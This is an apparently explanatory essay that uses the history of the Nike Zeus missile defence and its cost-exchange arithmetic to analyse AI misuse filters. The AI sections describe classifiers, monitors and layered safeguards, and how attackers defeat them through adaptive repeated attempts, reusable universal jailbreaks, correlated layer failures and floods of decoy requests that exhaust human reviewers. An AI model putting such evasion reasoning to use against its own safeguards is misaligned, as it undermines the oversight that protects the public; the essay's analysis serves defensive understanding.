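# Saturation and cost-exchange ratios: what missile defence can tell us about imperfect AI misuse filters

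## What do missile interceptors and AI misuse filters have in common?

Missile defence means destroying an incoming missile, or the warhead it carries, before it reaches its target. The defender usually does this by firing another missile, called an interceptor. In the 1950s the US Army began developing Nike Zeus, its first interceptor system against intercontinental missiles, and by the early 1960s officials, generals and scientists were arguing over whether to build it. Tests in the Pacific confirmed that Zeus could hit a warhead, but an attacker could overwhelm it by numbers, and the United States never deployed it.

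An AI misuse filter automatically checks requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, and blocks harmful ones, such as a request for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. The better filters stop most, but not all, of testers' attempts to get past them, and an attacker with a computer can make thousands of attempts.

So the two debates share a question. Is a defence that stops most attacks worth having if the attacker can send more?

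How many attacks a defence must stop depends on how much damage a single successful attack does. The Missile Defense Agency's *Nike Zeus* (2009), an official history of the programme, reports that air defenders in the Second World War could accept shooting down 10 to 15 percent of attacking aircraft, while the Army's planners of the mid-1950s wanted to stop 95 to 100 percent of nuclear missiles. One nuclear warhead can destroy a city, whereas a city can survive conventional bombing while losses wear down the attacking force. A bomber force that loses a tenth of its aircraft on every raid shrinks by about half after seven raids.

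Harms from AI misuse can be divided in a similar way. Fraud is a cumulative harm, which grows with the number of successes, so a filter that stops nine attempts in ten prevents most of the damage unless the fraudsters try much more often. Help with a mass-casualty weapon is a single-success harm, because one successful attempt is enough.

### How an interceptor battery works

Bell Laboratories, which led the technical work on Zeus, described the planned installation in *Nike-Zeus System*. An acquisition radar would update the position of every object in the sky every six seconds, and computers would project each path forward to see whether it ended in the defended area. A second radar would examine each cloud of threatening objects, up to about 22 nautical miles across, and pick out the likely warheads. A target-tracking radar would then lock on to one of them. Another radar would follow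 the interceptor as it climbed, and a computer would steer it until it exploded close enough to destroy the warhead, at a range of up to 75 nautical miles. The sequence has changed little since. *Sensors and Command and Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists early warning, tracking, fire control, discrimination (telling warheads from everything else) and kill assessment (checking whether the shot worked).

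Such a battery has two limits. One is the number of objects it can handle at once. Each Zeus target-tracking radar followed a single object, and the smallest practical battery had three of these radars. The Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group also assumed three radars, and its *Potential Contribution of Nike-Zeus to Defense of the U.S. Population* (1959) credited the battery with handling about four objects arriving together. Saturation means sending more attacks at once than a defence can handle.

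The other limit is stock. Bell's smallest battery held 24 interceptors, and WSEG's standard battery held 50. Exhaustion means making a defence use up its limited stock, and it doesn't depend on precise timing. A battery with 50 interceptors that fires two at each object, to improve its odds, has none left after the 25th object, even if the objects arrive an hour apart. Stocks still worry planners. During the US campaign against Iran, Shephard Media's *Is the US magazine of air defence interceptors deep enough* reported that the Pentagon had not yet replaced interceptors it fired in 2025, including those for THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles.

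A decoy is a cheap object that the defence must treat as a real attack. It exploits both limits because it occupies a radar and draws an interceptor. WSEG rated a Zeus battery highly against single warheads accompanied by decoys that the radars could distinguish from warheads, provided no more than three warheads arrived within about thirty seconds. The rating fell considerably if the radars could not distinguish them. However, WSEG's analysts were unsure whether anyone could build an indistinguishable decoy much lighter than a warhead. A decoy as heavy as a warhead takes the place of one on the missile.

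From the start, the main difficulty in missile defence was the number of warheads and how fast they arrived, rather than hitting any one of them. DDRE (1961), the office of the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, had high confidence that Zeus could destroy targets arriving at a low rate, but called the prospect of defending cities against a mass attack bleak. The Missile Defense Agency quotes Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, complaining about the system's "traffic-handling capacity".

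### How a misuse filter works

Whether a developer can enforce a filter depends on where the model runs. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on computers they control, so every request and answer passes through those computers. *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that this lets the company stack several safeguards. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, users can run it without the developer's filters and try attacks for as long as they like, with nobody to notice or ban them.

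The first safeguard on a hosted model is the model itself, which its developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests. The second is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the request, the answer or both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they work on Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills. When a classifier detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, it stops Fable 5 from responding, the user gets a notice, and a less capable model handles the request instead.

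*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences into six stages: training the model, screening the input, rewriting the input to neutralise it, intervening inside the model as it generates text, revising the output, and screening the output. Only the two screening stages are filters in the strict sense, because they pass or block text without altering it.

The remaining safeguards work more slowly. A monitor flags suspicious use for later action instead of blocking it at once, and it can pick up patterns that no single request reveals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists offline detection and "threat disruption" alongside refusals and classifiers. It also says the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff assess each flagged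 account or conversation in context, and the company can withdraw the user's access. The AI Brief's summary of the same statement adds that OpenAI may ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic, which has seen organised attempts to use its models for espionage, also holds that stopping such attempts takes more than blocking.

Some safeguards operate outside the flow of requests. Anthropic's access controls reserve certain capabilities for users it has vetted. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentions rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, teams that watch criminal forums for new techniques, and teams that patch the filters quickly.

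ARI also calculates that if each of five layers stops 90 percent of attacks, and the layers fail independently, only 0.001 percent of attacks get through all five. Layers help, but by less than this calculation suggests, because it is doubtful that they fail independently. An unusual request that gets past one classifier may well get past another trained on similar examples, much as a good decoy fools every radar that looks for the same features.

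### Leaks, false alarms and jailbreaks

The block rate is the share of harmful attempts that a defence stops, and the leak rate is the share it lets through. Both depend on which attempts one counts. Anthropic found that its first "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on examples generated from written rules, cut the success rate of attacks on a Claude model from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. That 4.4 percent is the leak rate across all attempts. The leak rate was about 5 percent among the attempts that would have beaten the unfiltered model, which is why the company could also report blocking 95 percent. Anthropic generated the 10,000 test prompts by machine, so these figures don't measure how often a patient person with one particular goal would succeed.

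Filters also make the opposite mistake, called a false positive, when they block or flag a legitimate request. The developer can trade one kind of error for the other. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much wider than for any earlier model. This lets fewer harmful requests through, but it interrupts more programmers' ordinary work. The rough equivalent for Zeus was firing an interceptor at a decoy, but that error used up the defender's interceptors, whereas a filter's false positives burden customers.

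A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards were meant to prevent. Most are narrow, meaning they unlock one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject area, so whoever has it can use it repeatedly. In early tests, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if that one technique got answers to all ten. Nobody in that round managed it. The distinction matters because a narrow jailbreak resembles one warhead getting through, while a universal one is closer to a lasting gap in radar cover.

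### The cost-exchange ratio

Strategists compare costs to judge whether a defence can keep up with an attacker who responds to it, because neither a leak rate nor a count of interceptors settles that question. The cost-exchange ratio is what the attacker must spend to get one more attack through, divided by what the defender must spend to cancel it. A ratio below 1 favours the attacker.

In a hypothetical case, a missile battery is already working at full capacity, so any extra missile gets through. An extra missile costs the attacker $10 million. To restore the earlier level of protection, the defender must spend $25 million on more interceptors and a share of another radar. The cost-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, is therefore 0.4. If both sides keep building, the defender pays $2.50 for every dollar the attacker spends. If the attacker can instead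 add a $1 million decoy that ties up the same equipment, a warhead already in the attack gets through. Restoring protection still costs $25 million, so the ratio drops to 0.04, even though the interceptors are as accurate as before.

News reports often invert the ratio, dividing the defender's cost by the attacker's. The first case then becomes 2.5 to 1, and a high number is bad for the defence. Readers need to check which cost comes first and whether the figure covers everything the defender must buy, because comparing the price of one interceptor with that of one missile leaves out the radars.

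WSEG's 1959 study used a related measure, the exchange rate, meaning the number of attacking missiles needed to defeat one Zeus battery. Turning this into a cost comparison requires the prices of the missile and the battery. WSEG cared about the exchange rate because an enemy who sees a defence being built can be expected to add forces until confident again of getting through, and that reasoning applies to any defence.

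For a misuse filter, the cost-exchange ratio would be the cost of finding one more way through divided by the cost of closing it, including the legitimate work that a stricter filter disrupts. Researchers have measured some of these costs, though rarely both for the same system.

### Differences to test

Missile interceptors and AI misuse filters can be described in the same terms, but conclusions about one may not hold for the other because they differ in at least four ways. Some of these differences favour the attacker and others favour the defender.

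An interceptor destroys itself when it works, whereas a classifier that has blocked ten thousand requests can block the next one just as well. Each check uses some computing time, and Anthropic acknowledged that its prototype classifiers used a lot of it, but the checks don't deplete a fixed stock. Human reviewers, however, have only so many hours in a day, and a flood of suspicious but harmless requests might use up those hours much as decoys would have used up Zeus interceptors. If exhaustion has a counterpart in AI, it is probably this limit on reviewers' time.

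Someone attacking a hosted AI model often pays the defender for each attempt, unlike a country launching missiles. The attacker usually needs an account, and Anthropic sells access to Fable 5 through subscriptions and usage credits, so a long campaign of failed attempts brings the company revenue that could help pay for the filter. The sums may be trivial compared with what a successful attacker could gain, and someone else pays for the attempts of an attacker who uses a stolen account.

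Attempts to get past a filter mostly come one after another, so an attacker can learn from each refusal and change the next request. A missile attack is most dangerous when everything arrives within the same minute, which leaves neither side time to learn from the first shots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which automated attackers adjust their strategy to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its own automated system for attacking its biological-weapons classifiers had matched or beaten the best human entry on all 24 combinations of question and classifier. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contest took weeks to months. Anthropic was testing its own classifiers, so it didn't risk being banned. An outsider making the same search would give the company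 a record of every failure, and the company could ban the account before the search was finished.

Unlike a warhead, which can be used only once and costs as much to replace, a jailbreak can be reused and shared at almost no cost. This is why Anthropic, in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, gives weight to how many tasks a technique works on and how easily others could obtain it. Defenders can also reuse a discovery. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases for every user, though it also produces more false positives in routine coding. A jailbreak's value therefore depends on how long it keeps working before the developer learns of it and how hard the next one is to find.

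## Why was Nike Zeus never deployed?

The United States never deployed Nike Zeus mainly because its civilian leaders came to believe that the Soviet Union could overwhelm the system for less than it would cost to expand it. They took about five years to decide, and the Army's allies in Congress kept disputing the decision. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, argued both for and against deployment.

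### The Army's plan and its critics

The programme began in March 1955, when the Army asked Bell Laboratories for an 18-month study of air defence in the 1960s. In June, the Army told Bell to concentrate on defence against missiles, because concern was growing about a future Soviet intercontinental missile. Many scientists doubted that anything could hit a warhead travelling at 24,000 feet per second. Bell ran some 50,000 simulated interceptions to show that it could be done. According to *History of ABM Development*, the laboratory's own account, nobody seriously challenged the point once officials had watched the simulations. But showing that one interceptor could hit one warhead did not solve a second problem, which Bell had already reported in December 1955. Decoys and closely spaced warheads might force the defence to engage up to 20 targets a minute.

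The Army awarded the development contract in February 1957. That August the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. In January 1958 the National Security Council gave missile defence the highest national priority. Neil McElroy, Eisenhower's secretary of defense, put the Army in sole charge of missile defence and so ended the Air Force's rival project, Wizard.

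The Air Force then attacked Zeus on cost, using a formula for the cost-exchange ratio that it had developed while working on Wizard. The formula favoured the attacker in almost every case. The Air Force ignored this result while it was still pursuing Wizard, then sent it to McElroy as soon as the Army had the job. McElroy saw that the services' budget rivalry was behind this, but he worried that the formula might be correct and asked for outside advice.

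McElroy turned first to a group under William Bradley that had been studying how American missiles could get past a Soviet defence. Bradley's group thought this would be easy. The United States could put several warheads on each missile without building more missiles, and the Soviet Union would need at least one more interceptor for every added warhead. The group told McElroy that the same reasoning applied to Zeus. ARPA, the Pentagon's new research agency, reviewed the group's report and broadly agreed. Herbert York, its chief scientist, thought the contest "so heavily weighted in favor of the offense" that no defence could succeed against an enemy intent on getting through. In 1959 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose members included the physicists Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Panofsky, advised against building Zeus without significant changes. The three assessments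 were not fully independent, since ARPA was reviewing Bradley's work, but none of them found a solution to the problem.

In 1959 the Army gave WSEG, the Pentagon's evaluation group, cost estimates for two proposed Nike Zeus programmes. The smaller had 60 batteries and would cost about $9.2 billion, including research and the first years of operation. The larger had 120 batteries and would cost about $14.6 billion. Both estimates left out the interceptors' nuclear warheads, and WSEG thought the Army had understated annual operating costs by a factor of two or more.

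The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the administration to commit to a faster programme, but it refused. The Missile Defense Agency records that neither McElroy nor his successor, Thomas Gates, thought early deployment was worth the cost, and that Eisenhower doubted an effective system was possible in the 1960s. Zeus was still in development when he left office in January 1961.

### Where the design fell short

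Zeus's radars were dishes on mechanical mounts, which had to turn before they could follow a new object. WSEG allowed about 30 seconds for a target-tracking radar to swing round to an object, settle on it, help to identify it and guide a salvo to it. A battery with three such radars could therefore engage about six objects a minute, while Bell had said it might need to engage 20. By 1961 the planned battery had grown to six tracking radars and 96 interceptors. The Department of Defense's *Program for Deployment of Nike Zeus* (1961), a draft memorandum from McNamara to Kennedy, estimated that this larger battery could defeat about 14 missiles a minute if they carried nothing to help them get through.

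Decoys made the shortage worse. In space there is no air to slow a light object, so a balloon keeps pace with a warhead and can look much the same on radar. Once both enter the atmosphere, the balloon falls behind. A battery could wait for this to tell them apart, but the warheads would come closer in the meantime. According to McNamara's memorandum, the delay meant that Zeus would intercept at about 20 nautical miles instead of 75, and protect a circle only about 10 miles in radius against an 8-megaton warhead. That is about 2 percent of the area WSEG had taken as a battery's nominal coverage, a circle 75 miles in radius.

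Waiting did not fully solve the problem either, because an interceptor took about 25 seconds to reach its target and had to launch before the sorting was complete. The battery could fire at every possible warhead, or at a few and hope to redirect the interceptors in flight. In 1959 WSEG was unsure whether a convincing decoy could be much lighter than a warhead. Two years later the Department of Defense expected that decoys weighing less than 2 percent as much as a warhead could pass for one down to 200,000 feet, which was low enough to draw fire. Nobody had yet tested these decoys in flight, or the methods for recognising them.

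The Pentagon's best evidence against Zeus came from its own missiles. By 1963 it planned to add a 250-pound package of decoys and similar aids to some of its Atlas missiles, whose nose cones weighed about 3,000 pounds. Zeus would have to fire between 2 and 18 interceptors at one such Atlas, and 12 seemed a reasonable guess. At 12 per missile, eight Atlases would use up all 96 interceptors in a battery.

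Even a lone warhead called for more than one interceptor, since WSEG gave a single shot an 80 percent chance of destroying it. One nuclear explosion also could not clear a whole cloud of objects. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, explained that a Zeus warhead released neutrons that heated and melted the core of the enemy weapon, but only at fairly short range.

Wiesner also worried about blackout. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere strips electrons from air molecules, and radar waves cannot pass through the region for a while. Zeus's own interceptors could black out its radars, or the enemy could set off a warhead early to do the same. Two American tests over the Pacific in August 1958 had shown how large the effect could be. WSEG was less alarmed. It reported a Bell calculation that ten seconds after a Zeus explosion at 250,000 feet, the acquisition radar's signal would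 still be ten times weaker across a region up to 25 miles wide, but that the region would shrink to about a mile within 100 seconds. Other radars could probably see round it. WSEG also warned that such estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten. Bell found that the loss of signal falls with the square of the radar's frequency, so it doubled the acquisition radar's planned frequency, which should have cut the loss to a quarter, but it never built that version. Blackout was a serious uncertainty, but the case against Zeus did not depend on it.

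### What it took to beat one battery

WSEG analysts quantified the traffic problem by asking how many missiles an enemy would have to send at a battery to be 90 percent confident that at least one would get through. They assumed that their standard battery would work as designed and that the enemy knew exactly what the battery could do.

The calculation uses a cost of $96 million per battery, which is the $11.54 billion investment in the 120-battery programme divided by 120. It therefore includes each battery's share of the long-range radars, but excludes research, operating costs and nuclear warheads.

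The break-even price of a missile is the cost of a battery divided by the number of extra missiles the enemy needs to overcome it. Suppose a battery costs $96 million and the enemy needs four more missiles to overcome it. At $24 million per missile, both sides spend the same amount. If the enemy can build missiles for less than that, it can overcome each new battery for less than the defender spent on it.

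WSEG did not estimate the price of a Soviet missile, but it used prices for American missiles elsewhere in the study. A Minuteman, the small solid-fuelled missile that the Air Force was about to produce in large numbers, cost about $3.25 million. A squadron of nine late-model Atlases cost $143.9 million, or about $16 million per missile. The last two columns of the table apply those prices to WSEG's figures. A ratio below 1 favours the attacker.

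| Attack | Missiles per battery | Break-even price | Cost-exchange ratio at Minuteman price | Cost-exchange ratio at Atlas price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous arrival, ten warheads per missile | 0.4 | $240 million | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Simultaneous arrival, one warhead per missile | 4 | $24 million | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Arrival spread over a few minutes, two heavy decoys per missile | 4 | $24 million | 0.14 | 0.67 |
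| Arrival spread over a few minutes, no heavy decoys | 16 | $6 million | 0.54 | 2.7 |
| Slow arrival, no decoys | 27 | $3.55 million | 0.91 | 4.5 |

The first row is the most damaging. A battery could handle about four objects arriving together, but a single missile with a cluster warhead delivered ten, giving a ratio of 0.4. The defender would therefore need two and a half batteries, costing $240 million, to counter one missile. WSEG judged that the United States could already build cluster warheads. It had not studied whether the Soviet Union could do so by 1965, but did not think it unreasonable to expect.

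In the second row, each missile carries one warhead and all the missiles arrive at once. Four occupy the battery and a fifth gets through. WSEG counted only the four extra missiles that the defence made necessary, because the enemy would have needed one even if the city had no defence. It also subtracted one in the other single-warhead rows, which is why its text gives 5, 17 and 28 missiles where the table has 4, 16 and 27.

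The third and fourth rows come from a simulation, run on an IBM 650 computer, that allowed for the difficulty of getting many missiles to arrive together. Arrival times were drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute, so about two-thirds of the missiles arrived within a minute of the average time. An object got through if all three radars were busy during the 12 seconds in which it could be engaged. Without convincing decoys, the enemy needed 17 missiles for a 90 percent chance of getting at least one through. With two heavy decoys accompanying each warhead, 5 missiles were enough, because they presented the radars with 15 objects.

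In the last row, the missiles arrive so slowly that the battery can deal with each one separately. This doesn't saturate the battery, so missiles get through only if interceptors miss or run out. WSEG called this "a quite poor strategy" for the attacker and used it to find the most that Zeus could achieve.

At the Atlas price, Zeus comes out ahead in the last two rows, by a factor of more than two. At the Minuteman price it loses in all five, although a modest error in either cost would reverse the last result. However, McNamara's memorandum noted that Minuteman had little payload to spare for decoys, whereas the much more expensive Atlas had plenty, so an attacker could not combine the lowest price with the most effective tactics. That matters least in the first row, where even an Atlas costs the attacker only 7 cents for every dollar spent on defence.

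These ratios apply to the start of an arms race, and WSEG expected them to get worse for the defender as the race went on. The defender has to place its batteries first, so the attacker can choose which cities to attack, and batteries around the others contribute nothing. WSEG left this effect out of its argument because it became important only when the defence was very large compared with the attack.

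WSEG concluded that Zeus had "principal value when the enemy acts less than optimally", by failing to use decoys or cluster warheads, or to time its missiles to arrive together. It added that the defence could also succeed if something besides money, such as a shortage of launching sites or an inability to coordinate a large attack, stopped the enemy from adding missiles. Without such a limit or a favourable exchange rate, WSEG wrote, nobody could have any confidence in the protection Zeus offered.

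They did not conclude that the United States should abandon it. They explained that their study was meant to show how to use a missile defence, since earlier work had established the need for one mainly on other grounds. They also pointed out that a saturation attack would defeat the country's defences against bombers, which it had built anyway.

### How a good interceptor loses

The last row of the table is based on a figure of 28 missiles, which depends on how the battery uses its 50 interceptors. The simplest policy is to fire one at each incoming missile. Each shot has an 80 percent chance of success, so the chance of stopping two missiles is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. The chance of stopping all of eleven missiles is 0.8¹¹, or about 9 percent, so an enemy who sends eleven has about a 91 percent chance of getting at least one through.

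At that point the battery still has 39 interceptors and has been neither saturated nor exhausted. It loses because it has to succeed every time, and its success rate is only 80 percent.

Firing more interceptors at each missile makes it less likely to get through but uses up the stock faster. Two interceptors have a 96 percent chance of stopping a missile, and three have a 99.2 percent chance. A battery that fires three at a time is very hard to beat for the first 16 missiles, but then has only two interceptors left for the seventeenth and none after that. WSEG found that the best way to maximise the number of missiles the enemy needed for 90 percent confidence of getting at least one through was to fire two interceptors at each of the first 22 missiles and one at each of the next six. The chance of stopping all 28 is then about 11 percent, and the twenty-ninth missile meets no defence. Changing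 the firing policy raised the number of missiles the enemy needed from 11 to 28 without any improvement in the interceptor.

The best policy depends on what the enemy is aiming at. If the battery's commanders knew that the missiles were heading for many separate hardened targets, and that the battery itself was safe, the best policy would be to fire one interceptor at each missile. This would destroy 40 missiles out of 50 on average, more than any other policy. WSEG thought that an intelligent enemy would prevent this by attacking the battery first. The battery's radars were much easier to destroy than a missile silo, so a warhead accurate enough to threaten a silo would almost certainly wreck the battery.

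### Was partial protection better than none?

Kennedy took office under heavy pressure to build Zeus. The Army had spread the contracts over 37 states, and advertisements in *Life* and the *Saturday Evening Post* described how the system would defend America. Wiesner recalled that Kennedy kept a pile of letters and documents about Zeus in the corner of a room and spent hundreds of hours on it. Kennedy was puzzled that scientists could not agree, and asked Wiesner, "How can there be such differences on a technical issue?"

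Much of the disagreement over deploying Zeus was about what kind of Soviet attack the United States was likely to face. Both sides could accept that Zeus would probably destroy a few simple missiles and probably fail against many sophisticated ones.

In 1961, McNamara initially decided to keep funding Zeus's development but not its production. He cited the familiar objections about decoys, saturation, cost and the system's own vulnerability. But he also thought that Zeus might force an aggressor to spend more on missiles and would make an attack harder to plan. He said that protection for even part of the population "would be better than none at all".

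By the end of September he had gone further. In the draft memorandum to Kennedy he recommended 12 of the larger batteries, with about 1,200 interceptors, to defend six cities and some 39 million people. He acknowledged that a purely technical appraisal would still not support deployment and that the exchange ratio favoured the attacker.

McNamara had other reasons to favour a small system. He thought the Soviet Union would probably make mistakes in designing its missiles, as the United States had. American engineers had recently learned that nuclear explosions could destroy their own warheads at greater distances than they had assumed. Any defence would also make Soviet leaders less sure of success and force them to divert missiles or payload to getting past it. A small system could also deal with an accidental launch, or with a country such as China or Cuba that might one day have a few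 simple missiles. McNamara also wanted an answer to Soviet boasts. Intelligence showed that the Soviet Union was developing missile defences on a larger scale than the United States, and he feared the political effect if only the Soviet Union appeared to have a defence.

McNamara's memorandum also contains much of the case against his own position. The first Zeus unit would take 48 months to become operational. The Soviet Union would learn of the plan and could generally add decoys to its missiles faster than the United States could adapt Zeus to them. The Pentagon knew this from experience, because news of Soviet work on missile defence had greatly boosted its own decoy programme. It is risky to count on an enemy's mistakes when that enemy has four years' notice. McNamara also warned that the government and the public might develop "an unwarranted faith" in a system of doubtful effectiveness.

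Daniel Flood, a Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania, made the sharpest argument for going ahead. He told McNamara that he thought the country had got over "wanting things to be perfect before we send them to the troops". He said that an enemy could kill him and he had no defence, so he would accept any reasonable risk to get a defence two or three years sooner.

McNamara replied that the government was already spending hundreds of millions of dollars to speed up the work. He thought it unwise to buy "a system which might not be an effective anti-ICBM device", and said Zeus was exactly such a system. Flood told him that he had "just about destroyed the Nike-Zeus".

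Flood's argument is strongest when the choice is between a flawed defence now and a better one later, and the flawed one can be improved in service. It is weaker if the flaw is built into the main components. The memorandum conceded that adding an array radar would change so many parts of Zeus that it would in effect be a new system. Money was also limited. McNamara believed that fallout shelters would save more lives for less money, and if he had to choose between Zeus and Minuteman, he preferred Minuteman.

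### The decision

The deployment that McNamara recommended never went ahead. In January 1962 the administration released money only for development. By then the danger looked less immediate, because an intelligence report had estimated that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 intercontinental missiles.

A better alternative was also emerging. In April 1962 ARPA gave McNamara a study of four possible systems, one of which became known as Nike-X. It addressed the two worst faults of Zeus. According to *Status of the Development of the Antiballistic Missile Systems*, Nike-X's phased-array radars could redirect their beams electronically in microseconds, so one radar could track many objects at once. A small, very fast interceptor called Sprint could be launched after the atmosphere had separated the decoys from the warheads and still reach its target in time.

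The tests went well enough to keep Zeus's supporters hopeful. On 19 July 1962 a Zeus was fired from the Pacific atoll of Kwajalein at an Atlas launched from California. Time's *Defense the Flyswatters* reported this as the first interception of an intercontinental missile. Bell's engineers counted it as only a partial success, because the interceptor had lost hydraulic power and passed about two kilometres from the target. The first full success came on 12 December. By November 1963 they had run 13 such tests. Nine succeeded, three partly succeeded and one failed. The tests confirmed Bell's claim, maintained since 1956, that Zeus could hit a single warhead.

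The Army now proposed to build both systems. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* describes a programme of 26 batteries. Sixteen Zeus batteries would defend twelve urban areas from 1967, and ten Nike-X batteries would follow from 1969. The Zeus sites would also receive Sprint missiles and array radars. The initial cost would be around $12.2 billion.

McNamara instead persuaded Kennedy that Zeus was not worth deploying. On 5 January 1963 he ordered the Army to develop Nike-X as a priority, keeping the Zeus missile only as its long-range interceptor. According to Bell's history, the technical reason was concern that by the early 1970s the Soviet Union could send large numbers of warheads with decoys that could be told apart from them only in the atmosphere. The political reasons it lists were the cost of defending the whole country, the fear that missile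 defence would be destabilising, and the prospect of protecting the main cities while leaving large areas undefended.

The following month McNamara told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Soviet Union could have a missile defence in place by 1966, while Nike-X should be ready by 1970. Strom Thurmond, a senator from South Carolina, called this a "defensive gap" and proposed to fill it with Zeus. On 11 April 1963 the Senate held its first closed session in twenty years to consider his case. Calling the session took only a motion and a second (Sloan, 1966, *The Reasons for the Calling of Confidential Legislative Sessions*), but Thurmond needed a majority to revive Zeus, and the Senate decided that Nike-X had more promise.

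## Does a poor cost-exchange ratio make a defence worthless?

The value of a defence with a cost-exchange ratio below 1 depends on whether the attacker can and will keep adding missiles, and on what those missiles would destroy. American officials argued over both points in the 1960s, and two recent wars with Iran have tested them in combat.

### The case against building

In 1966 Congress voted about $168 million to prepare to produce Nike-X, which had replaced Zeus, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy it. The Soviet Union had begun building a missile defence around Moscow. Late that year, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* advised against using Nike-X to defend American cities from a Soviet attack.

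Posture A, the lighter of the two deployments he examined, had two layers. About 1,200 long-range Spartan interceptors would protect the whole continental United States by hitting warheads above the atmosphere, and 1,100 Sprints would defend the 25 largest cities against some of the warheads that got past the Spartans. Posture A would cost $9.9 billion. Posture B would use 7,300 Sprints, defend 50 cities and cost $19.4 billion.

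McNamara then projected the deaths in an all-out war in 1976 that began with a Soviet strike. Without a missile defence, about 100 million Americans would die. Posture A would cut the number to 15 million and Posture B to 10 million if the Soviet Union did not respond to the defence, which he called "a most unrealistic assumption". Deaths would rise to 90 million if the Soviet Union added 200 mobile missiles to counter Posture A, and to 75 million if it added 650 to counter Posture B.

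He had good reason to expect a response, because the United States was already responding to the Soviet defence. It had spent about $1.2 billion over the previous five or six years on decoys and other devices to help its missiles get through. It was also speeding up work on a new submarine missile and planning to put three separately aimed warheads on each of its newest Minutemen. McNamara's advisers thought the Soviet defence was far inferior to Nike-X, but the Pentagon planned as if it might be just as good.

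By McNamara's own figures, Posture A would save 10 million people for $9.9 billion, or a little under $1,000 each, even after the Soviet response. It is strange, then, that he concluded a defence of the cities would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense". However, the saving would last only if the Soviet Union stopped at 200 extra missiles, and McNamara warned that the projections were highly sensitive to small changes in either side's forces. There were also cheaper ways to save lives. He had once estimated that saving a life would cost $700 with Zeus and $40 with a fallout shelter.

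He also compared what the two sides would have to spend. The result depended on how many Americans the Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill in retaliation to deter an American attack. The second column below gives the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount the Soviet Union would have to spend to regain that ability for each dollar the United States spent on the defence.

| American deaths the Soviet Union wants to be able to inflict | Soviet cost per dollar of US spending |
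|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

An attacker can undo the defence very cheaply if 22 million deaths are enough, but must outspend the defender to kill 66 million people. This is probably because the first missiles to get through would hit the largest cities, and each later one would kill fewer people.

Taken at face value, the table weakens McNamara's case. The Soviet response he modelled would restore the ability to kill about 75 million Americans in retaliation. That number is beyond the table's last row, so the response should have cost the Soviet Union considerably more than the United States paid for the defence. His argument depended on the Soviet leaders' determination as well as their concern for cost, and he acknowledged that they could offset the defence "provided they are determined to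 maintain their deterrent".

McNamara, however, expected the American costs to be 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimates. If the table used those estimates and the real costs were twice as high, every figure in the second column would halve and the Soviet Union would have the cost advantage in every row. He also expected political pressure to expand the system, because people in places such as Tampa and Birmingham would ask why their taxes were paying to protect New York. He thought a defence against the Soviet Union, once begun, would cost about $40 billion over ten years.

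### Where to put the interceptors

An Army study of Nike-X assumed that the Soviet Union would aim two missiles at each target, each with nine decoys, and calculated that 40 Sprint interceptors per target could counter them at a good price. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who reviewed the study, objected that the Soviet Union could choose its targets after the United States had placed its batteries. Without buying another missile, it could attack undefended cities instead, or concentrate on a few defended ones and overwhelm them.

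Kent found an answer in a 1957 paper by Robert Prim and Thornton Read of Bell Laboratories. Their method, now called Prim–Read theory, spreads the interceptors so that every attacking missile does the same damage wherever the attacker sends it. The attacker then gains nothing from choosing targets after the defender has placed the interceptors.

Suppose a country has three cities, with 6 million, 3 million and 1 million people. One warhead destroys a city, and each interceptor always stops one missile. With no defence, three missiles kill all 10 million people.

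If the country has seven interceptors and puts them all around the largest city, an attacker can destroy the other two cities with two missiles and kill 4 million people, or 2 million per missile. Prim and Read would put five interceptors at the largest city, two at the middle one and none at the smallest. Destroying the largest city then takes six missiles, the middle one three and the smallest one. Each of these attacks kills 1 million people per missile, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one target over another. With three missiles it can kill at most 3 million people, instead of the 10 million it could kill if the cities had no interceptors.

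Real interceptors sometimes miss, so planners work with average damage, but the principle is the same. Each improvement also costs more than the last. In the example, getting the damage down to half a million people per missile would take another ten interceptors. The first seven save most of the population from three missiles, but an attacker with ten missiles can still destroy everything. Seven extra missiles cancel seven interceptors, so the attacker wins the race if a missile costs less than an interceptor, and the defender wins if it costs more.

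Kent applied the method to the real figures and found that some protection was cheap, but that saving 90 percent of the American population would cost the United States $1.70 for every dollar the Soviet Union spent on missiles. Analysts then discovered that the official rouble-dollar exchange rate was badly misleading, and correcting it raised the $1.70 to about $6. McNamara's table is roughly consistent with this, since it gives a figure of $4 in the row for 22 million deaths, which was about a tenth of the population.

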